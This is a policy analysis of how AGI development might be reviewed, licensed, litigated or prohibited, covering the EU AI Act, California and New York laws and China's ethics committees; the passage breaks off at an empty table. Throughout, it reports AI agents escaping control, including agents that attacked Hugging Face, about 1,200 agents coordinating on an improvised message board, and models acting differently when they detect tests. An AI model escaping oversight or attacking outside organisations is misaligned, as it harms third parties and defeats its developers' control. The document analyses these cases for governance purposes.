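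Voluntary commitments can be made faster than laws. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but it did not enter into force until August 2024, with most of its duties due later still. The White House obtained its first voluntary commitments within eight months of ChatGPT's release, and the accord came about two months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Congress has struggled to keep pace. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said advances in technology had already made an earlier set of legislative proposals on AI obsolete. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and can pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk.

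There is also reasonable evidence that principles set expectations. Before Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, no leading developer had a written plan for what it would do if a model became dangerous. OpenAI published its own plan that December. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, the same month that 16 companies promised in Seoul to have such plans. Competition helped in this case, because a developer without a plan had begun to look careless.

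The evidence on blame is weaker. Critics could not have accused Anthropic of abandoning a pause if it had never promised one, and Wang and colleagues could not have scored companies if the White House had not published the commitments. A company that promises nothing escapes such criticism, which gives companies a reason to promise less. The criticism has also rarely harmed a company much. Google kept its new principles, and Anthropic did not restore its pause. Blame worked better when it came from people the company needed, such as the Google employees whose protests led to the 2018 promises.

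Voluntary principles have had their largest effect as drafts of later law. American regulators based their rules for human research on the principles in the Belmont Report. The European Union's AI Act drew on the expert group's guidelines that had disappointed Metzinger, and it prohibits some kinds of social scoring, one of his red lines. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which companies had first created voluntarily only two years earlier. Legislators could see from the existing frameworks what developers were able to do, and developers found it harder to argue that the requirement was impossible.

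But a voluntary promise can also replace a law, as critics of ethics washing fear. The 2026 accord could lead to legislation or substitute for it. It includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that "this is a start". Trump also signed the accord but continues to oppose federal legislation on AI safety.

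The American nuclear power industry has made self-regulation work well for decades. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees described its methods in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Inspectors graded every plant, and the institute's head read the grades aloud to the assembled chief executives, who did not want their peers to see them at the bottom. When operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania kept falling asleep on duty, the institute pressed the owner's board to act, and the company's top executives left.

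AI developers share some of the conditions that made this possible. There are few of them, and a disaster at one would damage them all. But electricity companies mostly served their own regions and had little to gain from overtaking each other, so they had low enmity in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's sense. A federal regulator could also close their plants, and it had shut down Peach Bottom before the institute forced out the managers.

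## Review required by law

The regulator that closed Peach Bottom did not need the owner's agreement, because running a nuclear reactor in the United States requires a federal licence. An approval law of this kind forbids an activity until a specified body agrees to it. Legislators can also make review binding in two weaker ways.

A disclosure law lets each company write its own safety policy but requires it to publish the policy and follow it. California's frontier AI law is mainly a disclosure law. The state can fine a company for breaking its own rules, but it cannot stop a release because those rules are too lax. An assessment law specifies what the company has to examine. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to test them and reduce certain risks. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the regulator can order it off the market if they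 do this work badly. An approval law requires a company to get permission before release. Drug regulators and hospital ethics committees have the power to give or refuse such permission, and China has extended ethics committees to AI.

| Law | Who is covered | What it requires | Who checks | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
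| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | A published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Attorney general; the emergency services office receives reports | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
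| China's ethics review measures | Institutions and companies doing ethically sensitive research | A committee's approval before work starts | The institution's own committee, plus outside experts for listed projects | Mostly warnings, suspension and loss of public funding | December 2023 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add other models with a similar reach. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first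 year. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began.

The act states these duties briefly, and the July 2025 code of practice gives the details. Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. When they release a model, they normally have to give the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. They also usually have to bring in independent evaluators, and they must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must satisfy the AI Office in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

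The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A Commission spokesman said in September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall would have little effect on a model whose weights the company had already published.

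In 2026 the EU postponed parts of its AI Act, but not the duties on general-purpose models. Rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The EU's AI Act is much less clear about internal models, because it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market.

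*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Legislating early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore trusts AI companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions. It requires them to disclose their evidence, lets officials check it, and expects to use what it learns to write better rules later.

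Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 itself lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

A law that holds companies to their own policies gives them a reason to promise less, because the state can fine them for breaking any specific promise. They can also change the policy. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The law did not prevent this and only required Anthropic to publish the new version and explain it. There is no evidence that the law caused the change.

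New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed a version that banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Ziosi reports that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

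### China's ethics committees

China's rules come closest to the medical model. Under measures that took effect in December 2023, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies must set up an ethics committee if they do research in sensitive areas of life science, medicine or AI. The committee needs at least seven members, including some from outside the institution. It must judge whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its balance of risks and benefits is reasonable, which is almost the same test as the Belmont Report's. It can approve the project, require changes or reject it, and it reviews continuing work at least once a year.

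Some projects need a second review by outside experts, organised by the authorities. These include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems used where people's safety or health is at risk. An agent capable of doing most jobs could easily fall into the second group, depending on where its developer meant to use it.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures specific to AI in August 2025, and a trial version followed in 2026. They direct committees to look at matters such as training data, bias, reliability and whether people can control the system. Small firms without a committee can use a shared service centre.

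Work may not start without the Chinese committee's consent, a power that no reviewer has under the EU, California or New York laws. However, the company appoints the committee, and a member who refuses an important project is refusing an employer or a client. China also requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. Much of that assessment tests for politically forbidden content, an example of how officials who can refuse a model on safety grounds can also refuse it for other reasons.

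### Enforcement so far

Regulators have imposed few penalties, though they have asked many questions. Chinese authorities do not seem to have publicised any penalty against an AI developer for skipping ethics review, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and reports that they went to more than 30 companies. The requests covered safety, security and copyright.

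The AI Office also sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' attacks on outside organisations. It had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these attacks. The Act's exclusion for research and testing could cover the attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. But the attack harmed a real company, and the code of practice expects its signatories to manage risks during development as well. By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall.

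California's law was first tested in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk but had not added the safeguards its own framework required at that level. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act alone for long periods, and said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026). The state has announced no penalty. Under a disclosure law, a dispute about safety can become a dispute about how to read a company's own framework.

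*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, five months later, SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The law requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The drafters had foreseen loss of control but set the reporting threshold too high for regulators to learn from a near miss.

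### Lawsuits over harm already done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore used much older law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while removing safeguards from experimental models and missing signs that agents had escaped. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

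The record of the incident partly supports him, because people had broadly foreseen an escape but not the cooperation among the agents. The complaint also discloses that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

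Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

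Penalties under California's unfair competition law could be far larger than under SB 53. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation, and the court decides what counts as a violation. If it counted a misleading statement made to a million customers as a million violations, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. But such cases can be slow. Californian local governments sued paint makers over lead paint as a public nuisance in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. If a case against an AI developer took that long, any court order would concern models that nobody had used for many years.

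Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups went further and asked a court to halt AI development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property. Even if they do, a single judge may hesitate to order a freeze that neither Congress nor the state legislature has voted for.

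OpenAI also faces suits from at least eight other states over harm to people who used ChatGPT, Boone reports. Florida sued first, and *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. In the EU, a new product liability directive counts software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective AI system will have to prove the defect and the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

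Liability makes a company review its own work, because the company may have to pay for harms it misses. This requires no specialist agency and no forecast of which harm will occur. But the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst risks of AGI, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction.

### Whether Washington can cancel the state laws

Congress can override (pre-empt) state AI laws, but it had not done so by early December 2026. SB 53 remained in force, and the RAISE Act was due to take effect on schedule.

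Opponents of state AI regulation have tried to block it through Congress and by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that supporters of pre-empting state AI laws tried to add the measure to the annual defence bill that November, and that 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to object. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The privacy group EPIC has contested every such move since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports its argument that no president or agency can erase a state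 law. An executive order does not repeal a state law, though a court could still strike the law down.

The most serious attempt at a bargain was a draft bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, require the leading developers to undergo audits twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

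The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to survive the election but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override his veto. A single federal rule would be simpler for companies than several state ones. Whether it would be safer depends on what it requires in place of state laws. Twice-yearly audits would add a check that SB 53 lacks, while freezing state laws without adding federal requirements would leave the United States with voluntary promises and lawsuits.

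### Objections to binding review

Critics of binding review complain that rules become outdated quickly, and SB 53 already looks dated in one respect after less than a year. The European and American laws both use the amount of computing in training to determine which models they cover. This is easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. Legislators can reduce the problem by letting a regulator update the details, as in the EU, where the Commission may change the threshold without a new act. Waiting for the technology to settle has become hard to defend, because the forecasts in Todd's record mostly erred by underestimating how fast AI would progress.

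Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so a missing report did not prove a breach. In 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

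Few companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator can notice when a report is missing. It is harder to tell whether a report is any good, and the penalties for a bad one vary enormously. California's maximum fine is $1 million, which a company earning $65 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's rate in September 2026, takes in every eight minutes. The EU's fine of 3% of revenue would be almost $2 billion for the same company. If regulators caught one breach in five, the expected fine would be $200,000 in California and $390 million in the EU. California's fine would hardly deter a company that gained anything worthwhile by breaking the law, while the EU's would deter it unless the gain was very large. A US Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, which Mills describes, would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Over a year, that is $91 million, or about 0.14% of the same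 company's revenue.

Regulators also know less than the companies they oversee. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post", 高 reports. Aviation shows the danger of letting an expert company do too much of the regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people.

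Regulators' limited knowledge of AI is a reason to give them more staff and stronger powers to demand information. Outsiders would probably not know about OpenAI's 80 losses of control if the attorney general had relied on what the company chose to publish. A regulator needs to know enough to ask for the right evidence and notice when a developer hasn't provided it, but it doesn't need to understand a model as well as the developer does.

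The cost to smaller firms depends on the thresholds legislators set. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue, and any firm that trains a model with 10²⁶ operations already has a large budget. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that adapts someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. These rules therefore place little burden on small firms. But the exemptions also create a risk that a little-known company will build a dangerous model with almost no legal obligations to the state.

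A company might also move abroad, but the AI Act would still apply to it as long as it sold to Europeans. Companies are more likely to withhold products from a market than to relocate. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, so Europeans avoided any risks from those models but also lost the benefits. Californian developers can't easily leave the state or stop selling there, because many of their staff and customers are there. China's rules are in some ways the strictest, yet its companies still build very capable models. A much heavier burden, such as a year's delay for each model, might still drive development elsewhere. Countries that wanted such a delay would need their main competitors to agree to it.

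### Auditors and standards bodies

Several proposals would use independent specialists to supply knowledge that government officials lack. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an independent standards body for frontier AI. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments set the safety results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government would withdraw the licence of any regulator that let standards slip.

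California has begun to build something similar. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws, one setting criteria for organisations that verify the safety of AI and the other creating a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check whether a company's controls comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, fearing that California's standards would conflict with national and international standards still in preparation. Neither law requires developers of frontier models to commission a safety audit.

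A state report published on 18 November recommends that the state fill that gap by setting minimum standards for all AI companies and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and use. Under its proposals, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents these measures as the state's next steps, but they are still recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

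Auditors need protection from the companies that pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors and banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The AI companies that signed the White House's Joint Commitment can still choose their own auditors. A standards body could assign auditors instead, or charge every developer a levy and pay the auditors itself, so that no company could punish an unwelcome finding by switching auditors.

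### Licences on the model of medicines and nuclear power

A licensing requirement would give the reviewer the power to refuse approval. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Drug and nuclear regulators offer two different patterns for such licensing.

Drug companies need a regulator's permission before they test a product on people and again before they sell it. They start with a few volunteers and move to larger trials as evidence accumulates, and the regulator bases its decision on the results. AI licensing could follow the same stages, with a model released first to a small group of users and later to the public. However, a drug stays the same after approval and acts on bodies much like those in the trials, whereas a model may behave differently when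 it detects signs of a test, and its developer may replace it within months. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on an ordinary new drug about ten months after it accepts the application, and at that speed a model would be out of date before anyone could use it. But the agency authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after the application, because its staff had followed the trials closely. Reviewers who worked alongside an AI developer from the start might also be able to decide quickly.

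Nuclear regulators control the dangerous activity, whether or not the operator sells anything. An American company has traditionally needed one permit to build a reactor and another to run it, and inspectors work at the plant. This approach suits AGI better in one respect, because a model can do harm during training or while only the company's staff are using it. A licence to release a model would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but a licence to train and test one might have, if it had required live monitoring and an inspector had found that OpenAI was not using the monitoring it had.

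Training frontier models also takes large data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide, so regulators could find most of the activity they were licensing. They would have more trouble deciding when to grant a licence, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to compare with a fixed limit. For now, regulators would have to rely on judgment, which would make their decisions easier for both companies and critics to challenge.

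## Whether review can conclude that AGI should not be built

Nearly all reviewers of AI judge one project at a time. Stanford's panel judges a grant proposal, a conference judges a paper, and a company's safety group judges a model. They may be able to refuse that project, but nobody has asked them whether anyone should build AGI at all. A regulator, similarly, could refuse to license one model and leave its developer free to start training the next.

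Anthropic came closest to such a review in August 2026, when it concluded in its risk report that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test. But the company was judging itself, and it relied heavily on its good influence over rivals. That reasoning can't justify AI development by the industry as a whole, because the industry has no rivals to influence.

Refusing to release a model is also different from refusing to build it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping a model internal would count as a refusal in a release review, yet the company would still have trained the model and could use it to develop a stronger one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

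### How acceptable steps add up

Suppose a company reaches AGI through ten successive models. Each time, reviewers accept a 2% chance of an irreversible catastrophe because the next model promises large benefits. The chance of getting through all ten steps safely is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The reviewers have therefore accepted a total risk of about 18%, which they might well have refused if asked to accept it at the start. To keep the total at 2%, they would have to limit the risk at each step to about 0.2%.

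In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects the idea that developers are "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that their choices change the odds. He is right that the odds can change, and the total depends heavily on whether they rise or fall.

| Risk at each step | First step | Tenth step | Total over ten steps |
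|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time | 2% | 0.004% | 4% |
| Stays the same | 2% | 2% | 18% |
| Grows by a fifth each time | 2% | 10% | 42% |

The calculation also treats the steps as independent. If all ten models relied on the same safety method, and the only danger was a 2% chance that the method was unsound from the start, the total risk would stay at 2%, and each safe step would be evidence that later steps would be safe too. That evidence would be much weaker if the method failed only in models above a certain level of ability.

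There is some evidence that the risk per step is growing. METR judged in October 2026 that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their abilities were limited, and those abilities are increasing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, warns in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence". Better safeguards could reverse the trend, but a reviewer who looks at one model at a time would not see whether they had.

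Radiation safety has an answer to this problem. Hospital and nuclear workers wear badges that record their exposure, and their employers must keep the running total below a limit, however small each dose is. Reviewers of AI could similarly set a limit on the total risk for the whole path to AGI and subtract the risk of each step they approve. All the companies would have to share that limit, since five companies taking ten steps each, with a 2% risk per step, would bring the combined risk to almost two in three. No company can track the shared total alone, and no regulator tracks it now. Estimates of AI risk are also far rougher than badge readings.

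### Prohibition until two conditions are met

Some people think the danger is already clear enough to stop work on superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute released a Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement's signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will keep it safe and under control, and "strong public buy-in". By the time the Center for AI Safety described it in its newsletter, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates and politicians from the left and right.

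The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would therefore allow a company to build an AGI that only matched people. The gap between such an AGI and superintelligence may be small in practice, because an AGI as good as the best AI researchers could help build a superintelligence soon afterwards.

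The case for the prohibition is that developers should have to show their technology is safe before they proceed, just as regulators require evidence that a plane can land safely before it carries passengers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the call for it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He sees it as an ordinary demand for safety measures on a technology that its own developers think has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

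Several signatories also say that controllable tools for medicine, energy and education can give people most of what they want from AI without superintelligence. The Belmont Report similarly tells reviewers to consider other ways of obtaining the same benefit. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins, which greatly helps drug researchers, but it can do little else. However, general models are now making discoveries that nobody built a special tool for. Mills says that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. Giving up general systems would probably sacrifice more science than the signatories suggest.

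The two conditions would also be hard to apply, because the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus or which country's public has to agree. If the conditions required near unanimity, the prohibition might never end, and if a narrow majority were enough, it might end while many experts still expected disaster. Somebody would need to settle this before the prohibition began, or each side would interpret the conditions to suit itself.

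Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, has worked out how governments might enforce a prohibition. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), he argues that governments should prohibit mainly a runaway process leading to superintelligence, and should manage the general AI that already exists through strong institutions. He thinks the prohibition has to be international because a developer could escape a local one by moving.

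Aguirre's plan depends on computing hardware. Software is easy to copy and send across borders, but the most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are expensive and very difficult to make. He compares the chips to enriched uranium and thinks they would be easier to control, because manufacturers can build security into them. A chip could report its location, block connections to chips outside an approved group, or stop after a set amount of computing until an authority renewed its permission. An inspector could then limit the size of a cluster to prevent a forbidden training run, without reading the developer's code.

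The method has weaknesses. Chips already in data centres may lack these features, and inspectors would have to keep lowering the permitted limit as training became more efficient. Whoever issued the permissions would also have great power, because by withholding them they could shut down a hospital's AI as easily as a dangerous experiment. But Aguirre's method gives regulators something physical to count, and without that a prohibition would depend mostly on trust.

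### A system without a defined purpose

A second group of critics objects to AGI as a goal, whatever precautions its developers take. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but cannot appropriately test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible.

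Developers of AGI intend it to do almost anything a person can do, including tasks nobody has thought of, so testers can't draw up a representative list of tasks. They can't measure the benefits properly either, because they don't know what the system is for. By contrast, an engineer who tests a bridge knows roughly how much traffic it will carry, and the doctors in the blood-pressure trial knew which patients would take the tablet, at what dose and for what purpose. Researchers also don't share a definition of the goal, and *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that talk of AGI has caused controversy in the field instead of helping it agree on one.

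A system with a defined purpose can still be unsafe. The American hospital algorithm had a narrow purpose and was still unfair to black patients. But because its purpose was defined, Obermeyer and his colleagues could find the fault by comparing patients' predicted needs with how ill they were.

Companies can reply that capability evaluations don't depend on a model's intended purpose. A tester can find out whether any model helps a beginner make a pathogen. This is a good answer for dangers that someone has already described, but it doesn't cover unforeseen ones, such as 1,200 agents cooperating through an improvised message board. A developer might also point out that nobody tested the computer for every possible use, and that regulators test particular uses, such as the software in an aircraft. That works while people decide what the machine does next, but an AGI that chose its own actions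 could put itself to a new use before any regulator had considered it.

Gebru and Torres have a sound argument against declaring AGI safe in general, but it doesn't show that every general system is too dangerous to build. They also trace the movement to build AGI back to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that racist and other discriminatory attitudes persist in the movement. Their argument about testing does not depend on that history or on anyone's motives.

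### What refusal would give up

Developers and their supporters mostly argue that refusing to build AGI would forfeit enormous benefits and that someone worse would build it anyway. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the first argument bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Bostrom's estimates of the harm from delay express a similar worry in numbers, with far more qualifications.

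Amodei (2026) combines both arguments in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, where he writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In the November sequel he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not specify what evidence would convince the company of this. Outsiders have reason to want that evidence specified in writing, because Anthropic withdrew its earlier promise to pause.

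Pachocki gives a different reason to continue. He thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them for defence against other AI, for example to secure computer networks before attackers get in. But he calls it absurd to race forward no matter what, and believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

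*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development. President Trump opposed them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that he feared a slowdown would give China an advantage, and *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (The Times of Israel) quotes him blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

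The argument about rivals applies to a refusal by one company or one country, and its force depends on how much more dangerous the rival is. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a careless rival has a 30% chance and will build AGI if the careful one refuses. Refusing then triples the risk, unless it helps persuade the rival to stop too. If the probability of that is p, the risk after refusing is 30% × (1 − p), which is below 10% only when p is more than two-thirds. If the rival's risk were 12%, p would only need to be more than one in six. People who agree about the danger of AGI can therefore disagree about refusal because they disagree about how careless a rival such as China would be, or how likely it is to stop.

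The race also matters less if the winner can't control what it has built. Aguirre thinks AGI would absorb power instead of giving it to its makers. In that case, the first country to build AGI would cause a disaster for itself and its rival.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate hard with China for a joint slowdown before deciding that an agreement is impossible. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland doesn't think a domestic slowdown can be enough, because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead.

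He and his colleagues have also estimated how long Amodei's proposals would delay the full automation of AI research. Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. In the model, this causes a delay of about two months. The 14-day version that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would cause a delay of about two weeks if the company kept it up. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that what developers now call pacing falls far short of refusing to build AGI.

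The prospects for a wider agreement are mixed. In a footnote, Amodei praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by early October Trump had rejected calls for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with President Xi.

### Two earlier moratoriums

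Biologists have stopped dangerous research before. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group worried that a laboratory bacterium carrying toxin genes or genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

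In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with conditions. Riskier experiments would need stronger physical containment and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the laboratories it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared infections failed to appear.

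The US government ordered the other pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and influenza at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. Francis Collins, who led the NIH, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects, ten of which then received exceptions. Advisers spent much of the next three years comparing the risks and benefits. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began requiring review by an expert panel before funding such experiments. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another suspension.

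| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Virus research, 2014–17 | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
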